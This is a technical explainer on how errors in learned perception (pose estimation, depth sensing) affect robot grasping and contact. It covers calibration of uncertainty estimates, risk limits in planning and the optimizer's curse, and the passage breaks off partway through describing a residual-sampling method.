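# Uncertainty in learned perception for robot manipulation and contact, and its role in safe planning

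## From sensor readings to motion: where errors enter

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects, including grasping, carrying, pushing and fitting them together. Software estimates where the objects are from camera images, touch sensors and the angles of the robot's joints, and every estimate is wrong by some amount. In learned perception, trained neural networks produce these estimates. Uncertainty here means how wrong the estimates may be, and planning is safe to the extent that the chosen motion keeps the risk of damage low despite the errors.

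### One pick-up, step by step

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to lift a soup can off a table. An RGB-D camera records a colour image of the scene and a distance for each pixel. A perception model finds the can in the image and estimates its pose, meaning its position and orientation, which can be specified with three numbers each. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025), the report on a public pose estimation competition, writes a pose as P = [R | t]. The rotation matrix R and translation vector t together convert every point of the object's 3D model to the camera's coordinates.

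The planner, the software that chooses the motion, now needs to know where to send the gripper. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, write the answer as a product of poses:

gripper in the room = (camera in the room) × (object relative to camera) × (gripper relative to object)

The last factor is a stored grasp, a place on the can where the fingers can close well. The middle factor is the perception model's estimate. If the estimate puts the can 5 mm too far left, the gripper's target also moves 5 mm left, and no later step corrects the error.

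After that the planner computes a path to the target, and the controller turns the path into motor commands many times a second until the fingers touch the can. *Contact-Free Grasp Stability Prediction with In-Hand Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the robot attempts the grasp and goes back to taking a picture if the grasp fails. An error in the estimate therefore shows up only as a failed grasp, which may already have knocked the object over. Closed-loop systems keep sensing while they move. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, built one that measures the gap between gripper and target 20 times a second and sets the arm's speed in proportion to it. Over the last 20 mm, though, the gripper advances without this feedback or any sideways correction until it makes contact.

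Perception models often give the planner a point estimate, a single best guess with no estimate of how wrong it may be. FoundationPose, a leading pose-estimation network, does this, and Sarowar and Kim (2026) point out in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* that a planner using its output treats the pose as exact. A fuller output is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the robot and the objects around it.

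A common shorthand for a belief is a best guess plus a covariance. For a position, the covariance is a three-by-three table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the error along each axis (the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error), and the other entries describe how errors along each pair of axes vary together. The covariance defines an ellipsoid around the best guess, stretched in the directions where the estimate is poor. For a full pose, which includes orientation, the table is six by six. This shorthand fails when a box may be facing either of two ways, because a single ellipsoid cannot represent two separate possibilities.

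Some newer robots have no separate pose estimate at all, because one network maps images straight to motions.

### What learned perception replaced

Before neural networks, pose estimation relied mostly on geometry. Some methods compared the image with stored pictures of the object, called templates. Others described the object by the distances and angles between pairs of points on its surface, then looked for matching pairs in the depth data. A third method, Iterative Closest Point (ICP), is still widely used. It starts from a guessed pose, pairs each point of the object's model with the nearest measured point, moves the model to reduce the distances, and repeats.

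When *BOP* (2018) compared 15 methods on a common benchmark, geometric methods based on point pairs beat the learned ones. *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid* (2023) found that by 2022 deep networks had clearly surpassed the point-pair methods in both accuracy and speed. Nguyen and colleagues report that the competition's best score on objects seen in training rose from 56.9 to 85.6 out of 100 by 2023.

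FoundationPose proposes many candidate poses, renders the object's model in each, adjusts the candidates to match the real image, and keeps the one that a scoring network rates highest, so it doesn't need a good first guess. Schneider, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures*, ran 20 real grasps under each of several difficult conditions. When the object was far from where the software expected it, no grasps succeeded with plain ICP and 85% succeeded with FoundationPose. When another object blocked part of the view, 10% succeeded with ICP and 70% with FoundationPose. FoundationPose was slower, taking 1.36 seconds per estimate on a graphics card, while ICP took 0.06 seconds on an ordinary processor.

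Networks can also fill in what a sensor fails to measure. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand could not grasp a transparent storage box using raw depth data, but succeeded in 10 of 20 trials using depth reconstructed by a network. In the other 10 trials, the robot attempted the grasp with a reconstruction that was not good enough.

### Where the errors come from

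Perception errors cause a large share of failed pick-ups. Of 26 failed trials in *FOCI Policy* (2026), a manipulation system that relies on FoundationPose, pose errors caused 54%, motion planning 27% and unstable grasps 19%.

Depth noise is the most predictable source of error. A stereo camera has two lenses a distance b apart and computes the distance to a point as Z = fb/d, where f is the focal length and d is the point's shift between the two images. A small error in d causes an error in Z that grows with the square of Z. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured noise of 0.17 mm at 12.5 cm and 2.71 mm at 62.5 cm on a wrist camera, close to the expected curve. Sideways error grows only in proportion to distance, so the ellipsoid of uncertainty is usually longest along the line of sight. Without a depth sensor, the ellipsoid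 is extremely elongated. Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?*, tested five estimators that use colour images alone and found that at least 80% of the position error lay along the viewing direction.

Occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view, often happens because the robot's own arm moves between the camera and the target while reaching. Hu and colleagues recorded 64% successful grasps with a fixed camera and 94% with a camera on a second arm, which moved whenever its view was blocked.

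Shiny and transparent surfaces are worse because, in addition to noise, reflections leave holes in the depth map and refraction makes the camera return the distance to whatever is behind the glass. In *MIR-Depth*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct such readings, but its mean depth error was still 6.8 mm, the lowest of the five methods they compared. They also report that the initial network predictions in this kind of method can be off by a few millimetres at a thin rim and by tens of centimetres in the interior of a strongly refracting object. Metal causes similar problems. When Schneider and colleagues wrapped parts of household objects in aluminium foil, the success rate with FoundationPose was 30%.

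A symmetric object looks the same in several poses, so no image can show which one it is in. This ambiguity may not matter. In *A Rapid Deployment Pipeline for Autonomous Humanoid Grasping Based on Foundation Models* (2026), about 70% of the rotation error for a drink bottle was rotation about the bottle's own axis, which does not affect a hand closing around a cylinder. Rotation error would matter a good deal for a mug with its handle hidden.

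Camera misalignment enters through the first factor of the product above, the camera's place in the room. A shift in the assumed camera position adds a constant offset to every object's estimated position. A tilt adds an error that grows with distance, as *RoboCulture* (2025) derives for a laboratory robot; one degree comes to about 17 mm at one metre. These errors are hard to notice because they do not show up as scatter. A robot can measure a still object a hundred times, get nearly the same answer each time, and still be wrong by a centimetre. Hu and colleagues deliberately shifted the assumed camera position by 30 mm. Success fell to 30% when the software located the gripper and target separately, but stayed at 86% when it measured the gap between them in a single image, where the offset cancels.

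Finally, the object may be unlike anything in the training data. In pose estimation, the gap between new and familiar objects has narrowed. Nguyen and colleagues report a best score of 82.1 for new objects and 85.6 for familiar ones. The gap is wider in the step before pose estimation, finding the object in the image, where the best scores were 52.0 for new objects and 79.8 for familiar ones.

### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

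These sources need different remedies, and the literature sorts them into two kinds. Noise uncertainty (also called "aleatoric") comes from sensor noise, such as depth camera jitter, or from real ambiguity, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty ("epistemic") comes from the model's limited training or wrong assumptions, and more data could reduce it. For example, a network whose training data included no whisks has model uncertainty about whisks.

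The border between noise and gaps in knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. For example, the false depth readings from a glass jar depend on the thickness of the glass, what is in the jar and what stands behind it. For a network that receives one image and one depth map, the error left after training looks like random scatter, and more images of the same sort will not reduce it, so it counts as noise. A richer model that represented the thickness of the glass could predict part of that scatter, and that part would then count as a gap in knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states more generally that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, the split depends on the class of model chosen. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is chance to an onlooker but largely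 predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

It is useful for a robot to know what would reduce the error. More training images help with the whisk but not with the mug whose handle is hidden, where a second view from the other side helps instead. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that seems irreducible.

### Why contact is different

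When a robot arm moves through free space, the planner can allow for errors in perception by keeping the arm away from obstacles. If position estimates may be off by 5 mm, a 50 mm margin makes the error harmless. A robot that has to touch an object cannot keep a margin from it, because contact requires closing the gap.

The physics also changes at the moment of touch. A contact mode describes which surfaces are touching and whether they stick, slide or separate. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) stress that the equations of motion switch abruptly between modes, so a safety argument that holds in free motion may fail once the finger lands. They add that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces. Stiffness is the force that builds up for each millimetre by which the commanded position overshoots the surface,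 so a 3 mm error produces a much smaller force with a soft rubber fingertip than with a rigid one.

A few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close on air, grip the object firmly, or strike it on the way in. Burde and colleagues simulated millions of grasps and sorted the failures into no contact, slipping and collision. Small pose errors often did no harm, but success dropped sharply once the error passed a threshold. The threshold depends on the task. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), a robot that handled LEGO bricks without visual feedback began to fail much more often when its calibration was off by more than 0.8 mm.

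Standard accuracy tests can be too coarse to catch pose errors that make grasps fail. Sarowar and Kim added random errors of 5 mm per axis to correct poses. About 95% of the scenes still passed the usual benchmark criterion, yet simulated grasp success fell from 86% to 76%. Median errors also don't show how large the worst errors are. In trials by Joyce and colleagues, one estimator had nearly the same median position error for a cracker box (8.8 mm) and a bleach bottle (8.3 mm). But the worst tenth of its errors began at 13 mm for the box and 56 mm for the bottle, and a parallel gripper succeeded 86% of the time with the box and 20% with the bottle. The bottle's shape is harder to grip, which explains some of the difference in success. Still, a planner given only the median errors would have had no basis for treating the two objects differently.

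Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* that images from external cameras alone may not reveal the state of contact, which is one reason for putting touch sensors in robot fingers.

### A fingertip and a glass jar

In a simple example, a robot fingertip moves in a straight line towards a glass jar, which it has to touch without breaking. The jar is braced from behind, so it cannot slide or tip when pressed. The perception model estimates from camera data that the surface of the glass is 10 mm ahead of the fingertip.

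The contact stiffness is 2 N per mm, so each millimetre of commanded travel beyond the true surface adds 2 newtons of force. Treating stiffness as constant is a simplification, but a reasonable one over a few millimetres. Zhou and colleagues give the classical formula for an elastic sphere pressed into a thick elastic surface, in which force grows with indentation depth to the power 1.5, so a real soft fingertip stiffens as it presses.

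The glass may be nearer or farther than the estimated 10 mm. The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. This size is realistic, because Sarowar and Kim measured a median position error of 4.4 mm for FoundationPose on ordinary opaque objects, and glass is harder to locate.

The perception model, however, reports a standard deviation of only 2 mm, while the true figure is 4 mm. The model is therefore miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the outcomes occur. The planner does not receive the true figure, so it uses the 10 mm estimate and the reported 2 mm to set how far and how fast the finger moves.

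## What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be calibrated

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In the glass jar example, the model reports a standard deviation of 2 mm when it should report 4 mm. Its 90% interval for the distance to the glass therefore extends 3.3 mm either side of the estimate and contains the surface only 59% of the time. A single touch would not reveal the problem, because a 3 mm error is unremarkable under either standard deviation. Calibration is a property of a long run of estimates, and its exact definition depends on what the model outputs.

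### Probabilities, intervals and poses

The simplest output is the probability that an attempt will succeed. Let C be the probability stated before the attempt, and let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard definition:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

Among all the grasps given an 80% chance, 80% should succeed.

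A model that estimates a number, such as a distance, can output a distribution, which gives an interval at any confidence level. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) defines calibration through quantiles. The predicted p-quantile is the value that the true number should fall below with probability p. The model is calibrated if, for every p, the true number falls below that value in a fraction p of cases in the long run. The interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile then contains the true number 90% of the time.

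This definition averages over all cases, which makes it surprisingly easy to satisfy. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, construct a model that picks the width of each prediction at random, ignoring the input. With a suitably heavy-tailed distribution, the predictions that are too wide exactly balance those that are too narrow, and the model passes at every level. They propose a stricter condition, which applies separately to each stated standard deviation σ:

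mean of (estimate − true value)², over cases with stated standard deviation σ, = σ²

In the jar example the stated variance is 4 mm² and the mean squared error is 16 mm².

For a pose, the output is a distribution over poses or a set of them. The definition in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) works for any predicted distribution: among the cases in which the model outputs a distribution Q, the true answers should themselves follow Q. The paper proves that such a model also has correct coverage, meaning that the region holding the most probable 90% of poses contains the true pose at least 90% of the time. For a set S(x) computed from an image x, the requirement is

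P(true pose is in S(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted rate of misses, 0.1 for a 90% set.

All six numbers in a pose have to be right at once, and regions that each have good coverage can have poor joint coverage. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, detected several known points on each object and drew a region around each that contained the true point a little over 90% of the time. The set of poses consistent with all the regions contained the true pose in only 56.5% to 72.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. With ten points, 90% coverage of each point guarantees nothing about joint coverage, because ten miss rates of 10% can add up to 100%. If the misses were independent, joint coverage would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

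*Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) reports coverage above 90% for each component of the pose at a stated 95%, and describes this as a good sign. But 90% coverage for each of six components guarantees only 40% coverage for the whole pose. One remedy is to require higher coverage of each component. In a three-dimensional example in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021), 90% joint coverage required limits at the 99.38% level in each direction. Another remedy is to score each image by its worst point, so that a single threshold applies to all the points together, as Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada do in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026).

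### The usual measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups N attempts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and observed success:

ECE = Σ (attempts in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − mean stated probability in bin|

Suppose a robot gives 60 grasps a 90% chance of success and 48 of them succeed (80%), and gives another 40 grasps a 60% chance and 24 succeed (60%). The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by its share of the grasps, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For numeric predictions, *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) describes a version that averages the gap between stated and observed frequencies over many quantile levels.

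Coverage at a stated level is a simple count:

coverage = (cases whose true value lies in the interval) / N

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability, or probability density, q that the model gave to what actually happened:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log q(what happened)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. Zollo and Zemel point out that NLL penalizes confident failures very heavily. A failed grasp adds 2.3 to the NLL if the stated chance of success was 90%, and 6.9 if it was 99.9%.

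The table shows these measures for four invented estimators of the distance to the glass jar. Their errors are normally distributed around zero. The ECE column averages the gaps at the two interval levels shown.

| Actual standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 2 mm | 26% | 59% | 0.27 | 3.61 |
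| 4 mm | 4 mm | 50% | 90% | 0 | 2.81 |
| 4 mm | 8 mm | 82% | 99.9% | 0.21 | 3.12 |
| 1 mm | 0.5 mm | 26% | 59% | 0.27 | 2.23 |

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from overcaution, although only overconfidence is likely to break the jar. Coverage shows the direction of the error. The estimator in the last row has the best NLL even though it is as overconfident as the one in the first row, because smaller errors also lower NLL. A developer who compared NLL alone would choose it and give the planner 90% intervals that miss the true value 41% of the time. This case is easy to fix with the method of Levi and colleagues, which multiplies every stated standard deviation by one constant fitted on held-out data. A factor of 2 would calibrate this estimator and lower its NLL to 1.42.

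### Accuracy, sharpness and ranking

The table also shows that calibration is different from accuracy. The estimator in the second row is perfectly calibrated, although it is four times less accurate than the miscalibrated 1 mm estimator. Sarowar and Kim's tests show the same difference with real images. FoundationPose passed the standard accuracy criterion in 99.7% of scenes, but a planner that treated its poses as exact succeeded in only 90.2% of simulated grasps on the quarter of scenes where it was most confident. The success rate was 98.8% when the planner instead averaged over a distribution of likely pose errors.

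Sharpness is how narrow the estimate is. It depends on the predictions alone, so a very sharp estimate can still be wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. It shows why both matter with the example of a weather forecaster who ignores today's weather and always issues the long-run distribution for the place. This forecaster passes the quantile test. A robot's perception model would do the same if, for every image, it output the distribution of places where soup cans have stood on the table before. Its 90% region may contain the can 90% of the time, but the region covers most of the table, which is too large an area to guide a gripper. An overconfident model, as in the jar example, is sharp but not calibrated.

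A model is calibrated in the strict sense if the true answers follow each distribution it predicts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, for such models, minimising a loss that rewards correct probabilities, such as negative log-likelihood (NLL), is equivalent to maximising sharpness. NLL is therefore a fair way to choose between two models once both are calibrated.

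An estimator ranks cases well if its larger stated uncertainties go with larger errors. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm on opaque objects and 7 mm on glass, with equal numbers of each. If it always reports 5 mm, the square root of the average squared error, it satisfies the condition of Levi and colleagues exactly, because 5 mm is the only value it reports. But the robot cannot use that constant value to identify which images give less reliable estimates. Levi and colleagues suggest checking how much the stated uncertainties vary from case to case, and here they do not vary. Conversely, halving every standard deviation reported by a calibrated estimator leaves the ranking unchanged but, with normal errors, reduces the coverage of its 90% intervals to 59%.

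Sarowar and Kim compared two ways of building a distribution from FoundationPose's past errors. One drew errors at random from all earlier images of the object, and the other drew them from the images most similar to the current one. Coverage of the position error at the 90% level was almost the same, at 85% for the first and 84% for the second. The rank correlation between stated spread and actual position error was 0.38 for the first and 0.65 for the second, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none. The better ranking made little difference to grasp success in that simulated test, which was 85.7% for the first and 85.9% for the second. It should help more when a robot can decline to act or take another look.

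### Good averages, bad groups

Reported coverage is usually marginal, meaning that it is averaged over all cases. Suppose half the objects a robot handles are opaque and half are transparent, and its 90% intervals for position contain the true value for 98% of the opaque objects and 82% of the transparent ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but the intervals miss for 18% of transparent objects, nearly twice the 10% miss rate that a 90% interval implies.

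If half the objects are transparent and half are opaque, coverage of the transparent ones must be at least 80% for the average to be 90%, because coverage of the opaque ones cannot exceed 100%. Coverage can fall further in a smaller group. If only one object in ten is transparent, the intervals could miss every transparent object and overall coverage could still be 90%.

Group-wise coverage is the stronger requirement that

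P(true value is in the interval | kind of case = g) ≥ 0.9, for every kind g

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to choose the size of prediction intervals or sets. Chenni and colleagues state that its basic form guarantees only marginal coverage.

Opposite errors can also cancel in an average. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who assigns each forecast at random to one of three assistants. One always predicts too high, one always predicts too low, and the third gives too wide a range. Every forecast is wrong, yet the pooled frequencies stay within about 0.3 percentage points of the stated probabilities. A camera system that errs to the left on one shelf and to the right on another could also pass a pooled test.

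Ideally, coverage would be right for each individual image, but developers cannot test this when each image occurs only once. They therefore have to measure coverage over groups of images, chosen for example by material, by how much of the object is visible, or by whether the robot is touching it. Finer groups contain fewer cases, so measured coverage varies more by chance. With 50 transparent objects in a test, it typically shifts by about 4 percentage points.

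### Hidden handles

When a mug's handle is hidden, many orientations fit the image equally well. Manhardt, Arroyo and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data*, show that a network trained to give one answer learns to predict the rotation closest on average to all the valid ones. For a box that may face either of two opposite ways, that rotation can be sideways, which is never correct.

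The same definition of calibration applies to this case. Suppose the handle is out of view whenever it lies in a 120° arc at the back, and all angles in the arc are equally common. A calibrated distribution is then flat over the arc, and a 90% set has to include 108° of it. We can test this with one recorded pose per image if we have many such images, because the recorded angles should spread over the arc as predicted.

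Labels cause more trouble when several poses count as correct. The BOP benchmark used one list of equivalent poses per object for every image. *BOP-Distrib* (Meden, Brazi and colleagues, 2024) instead made a separate list for each image of a set of industrial parts, based on which surfaces were visible. With the new lists, the number of leading methods for familiar objects that scored above 80% fell from 29 of 30 to four, and most scored below 65%. The old lists had counted wrong poses as correct in images where a distinguishing feature, such as a hole, was visible. A coverage test that used the old lists would be too lenient for the same reason.

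### Millimetres and degrees

Position and rotation errors have different units, so there is no natural way to combine an error of 3 mm and 5° into one number. Defining a set of poses therefore requires a rule for which errors count as equally large. One option is to set separate limits for position and rotation. If each limit holds with 95% probability, both hold together with at least 90% probability.

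Another option is to convert the translation and rotation errors to a length. Meden and colleagues use the largest distance between a point on the object's surface in the estimated pose and the same point in the true pose. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the axis by 2r sin(θ/2), so 5° moves a point 20 mm from the axis by 1.7 mm and a point 100 mm away by 8.7 mm. This measure suits a planner that has to avoid the whole object. It can be too strict for a gripper that touches only one part. For the fingertip approaching the jar, the error along its path matters most.

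### Rare failures

Calibration measures that average over predictions barely change when the probabilities of rare events are wrong. If a robot predicts a 0.1% chance of breaking the object on each grasp and the true figure is 1%, it understates the risk by a factor of ten, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.009.

Direct testing takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a failure-free run has to be so long that a robot with p = 0.001 would manage it at most 5% of the time:

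0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 grasps takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 50 hours at one grasp a minute. In general, showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so 100 such trials support only a rate below 3%. If one trial fails, the requirement rises from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Even a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 grasps has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the first 3,000.

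The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Repeating the same 30 scenes 100 times provides little evidence about how the system will perform in a new one. To support the same limit separately for opaque and transparent objects, a developer would need about 3,000 failure-free trials with each.

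## Why safe planning needs calibrated perception: the argument and its critics

The case for calibrating perception before planning with it rests on five premises:

1. A planner's safety check takes the perceived state as its input.
2. A limit on risk holds in reality only if the stated probabilities match how often failures happen.
3. In contact, small errors have large consequences.
4. A planner searches for the action that looks best, so it favours actions whose merits the model overestimated.
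5. Learned perception models do not supply calibrated uncertainty by default.

If all five premises are true, a planner that uses an unmodified learned perception model will exceed its risk limit. Critics can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion, because robots have other defences against error, such as soft grippers and force sensors.

### The safety check and the risk limit

Before a robot moves, its planner tests candidate motions in a model of the scene, for example by simulating each grasp at the object's estimated pose. The results can be wrong if that estimate is wrong. In one of Sarowar and Kim's test images, the planner's chosen grasp succeeded in every simulation at the pose FoundationPose estimated, but dropped the object when simulated at the true pose.

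A planner that also receives an uncertainty estimate can keep the probability of damage below a stated limit, a requirement known as a chance constraint. But the planner can only apply the limit to the probability it computes. In the glass jar example, where the model puts the glass 10 mm ahead, suppose the fingertip travels fast at first and has to slow down before it reaches the glass. The planner leaves a margin of two reported standard deviations, or 4 mm, so the fast motion ends after 6 mm. The finger hits the glass at full speed if the surface is less than 6 mm away. The true standard deviation is 4 mm, so the margin is only one true standard deviation. With Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

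stated risk = Φ(−4/2) = Φ(−2) = 2.3%

actual risk = Φ(−4/4) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%

The finger strikes the glass seven times as often as the planner computes. A stricter limit widens the gap between the two figures:

| Margin | Stated risk | Actual risk | Actual ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 6 mm | 0.13% | 6.7% | about 50 |
| 8 mm | 0.003% | 2.3% | about 700 |

The opposite mistake, overestimating uncertainty, wastes time. If the model gave a standard deviation of 8 mm, two standard deviations would be 16 mm, more than the distance to the glass, and the finger would have to move slowly from the start.

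Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, measured the gap between predicted and observed collision risk for a simulated mobile robot driving down a corridor full of pedestrians. When they deliberately made the robot's predictions of pedestrian movement overconfident, the planner's average predicted collision risk in the most crowded scene was below 0.1%, but the robot was within collision distance of a pedestrian in about 5% of time steps. Wrong uncertainties were only part of the cause, because the predicted risk was too low even when the uncertainties were inflated (at the closest, 1.6% predicted against 4.1% observed).

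### Small errors near contact

The third premise rests on the stiff contacts and sharp failure thresholds described earlier, but the size of the effect depends on the task. Burde and colleagues simulated grasps with nine grippers and two pose-estimation networks. Grasps that worked with a perfect pose worked 89.9% of the time with FoundationPose's estimates and 59.4% with MegaPose's. MegaPose's errors more often made the gripper miss the object or lose its hold. Position error predicted failure well, but rotation error predicted it poorly.

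In *Human Universal Grasping* (2026), recorded human grasps replayed in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time. Shifting the grasps by 2 cm along each of three axes roughly halved the success rate on medium and large objects and cut it to below 20% on small ones.

Other tasks tolerate larger errors. *FOCI Policy* kept high success rates under heavy pose noise when placing a phone on its base or stacking wine bottles, though its precision tasks still needed reliable poses. The premise therefore holds for tight fits, small objects and fragile surfaces, but is weaker elsewhere.

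### Why the best-looking grasp disappoints

Suppose a planner scores 16 candidate grasps, and every one of them would in truth succeed 70% of the time. The scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they are right on average. But the planner executes the grasp with the highest score, and the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The expected score of the chosen grasp is therefore

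0.70 + 1.77 × 0.1 ≈ 0.88

The best-looking of the 16 grasps has a predicted success rate of 88% but succeeds 70% of the time. If the planner accepts only grasps with a predicted success rate of at least 85%, a grasp picked at random would wrongly pass 6.7% of the time, whereas the best-looking one would wrongly pass 67% of the time.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when the estimates are unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of options. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two for 30. The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an average of 0.85 when the true values are equal and 0.21 when they are two standard deviations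 apart.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score by using Bayes' rule to combine it with prior knowledge. Suppose a robot's grasps succeed 70% of the time on average, and the true rates vary from grasp to grasp with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same size as the scoring error. Bayes' rule then halves each score's distance from 0.70, so a score of 0.88 becomes 0.79. The corrected scores are calibrated, and the grasp with the highest score no longer succeeds less often, on average, than its score predicts. The correction only works if the planner has an accurate estimate of how large the scoring errors are, which an uncertainty estimate should provide.

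Learned scorers show the effect in practice. *Deep Dexterous Grasping of Novel Objects from a Single View* (2019) used a network to predict whether a grasp would succeed, then adjusted grasps to raise the prediction. In all six variants tested, predicted success rose but actual success in simulation fell. Using such a network only to rank ready-made candidates, a milder form of selection, removed more than half of the remaining failures.

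Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that plan with a scorer trained on preferences between pairs of recorded motions. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs. When a planner searched hard among 256 variations of that policy's actions, using a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, the drawer opened in none of 20 runs, although the scorer agreed with the human labels on 97% of held-out pairs. Another scorer, trained on 500 synthetic labels, was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true value of the planner's own candidates. These scorers judge task progress, not poses, so the experiments are evidence about search and only indirectly about perception.

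Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how misleading the scores can be. When a planner picks the single best of N candidates, the true gain over a random pick can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

σ × √(N − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors across the candidates. With 16 grasps and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.39, about twice the 0.18 that independent errors produce on average. The worst case occurs when one grasp carries nearly all the overestimate, for instance because it lies in a region where the model has seen no data.

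An ordinary calibration test can miss this problem because it covers typical actions, while the planner picks unusual ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing policies from data, where neither calibration nor held-out data is enough to rule out gains that are not real. In planning for self-driving cars, *SAFER* (2026) shows that the loss from a wrong choice depends on the model's errors on two candidates, the chosen one and the truly best one, so good accuracy on the others does not help. Developers therefore need to test the stated probabilities on the actions their planner selects.

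### What perception models report by default

FoundationPose outputs no uncertainty estimate. Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call deep pose estimators "notoriously overconfident" at the start of *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*.

Networks that do output a distribution often learn it by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL). With unlimited data, NLL is lowest for the correct distribution. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) explain in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* how this training can go wrong in practice. For a normal distribution, one term of the NLL falls as the distribution narrows and another falls as it widens, and a network may settle on a width that is too small or too large. They used a different loss to train networks that predict where pedestrians will walk. This loss compares the distribution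 of the errors with the distribution implied by the predicted widths. The networks' confidence levels became more reliable, and a planner that used them performed better in scenarios taken from real pedestrian recordings.

### A test with real images

Sarowar and Kim's LM-Grasp benchmark isolates the effect of pose uncertainty on grasping. It contains 15,800 real colour-and-depth images of 13 household objects and toys, with 16 candidate grasps for each image. A physics simulator tests each grasp on a scanned model of the object at its annotated pose, which is treated as the true pose. The gripper closes and lifts by 12 cm, and the grasp succeeds if the object ends up at least 5 cm above its starting height.

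In their final comparison, on 2,579 test scenes, Sarowar and Kim found that 99.7% of FoundationPose's pose estimates passed the standard accuracy test, which requires an average error over the object's surface below a tenth of its diameter. But a planner that treated these estimates as exact chose a successful grasp in only 79.1% of scenes, compared with 85.6% when it used the annotated pose. No planner could have exceeded 87.7%, because the other scenes contained no successful candidate grasp.

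They closed the gap without changing FoundationPose, by using its past errors on similar images. The method has four steps:

1. They ran FoundationPose on 8,942 annotated training images and stored the error of each estimate, called a residual. They recorded rotation errors relative to the object and position errors relative to the camera, so that depth errors stay aligned with the line of sight.
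2. For each image they also stored ten features that a robot can compute without knowing the true pose. These include how far the measured depth points lie from the surface of the posed model, how well the model's outline matches the visible object, and the viewing direction.
3. For a new image, the method finds the 64 training images of the same object with the most similar features. It draws 16 of their residuals at random and applies each to the new estimate, which gives 16 possible poses.
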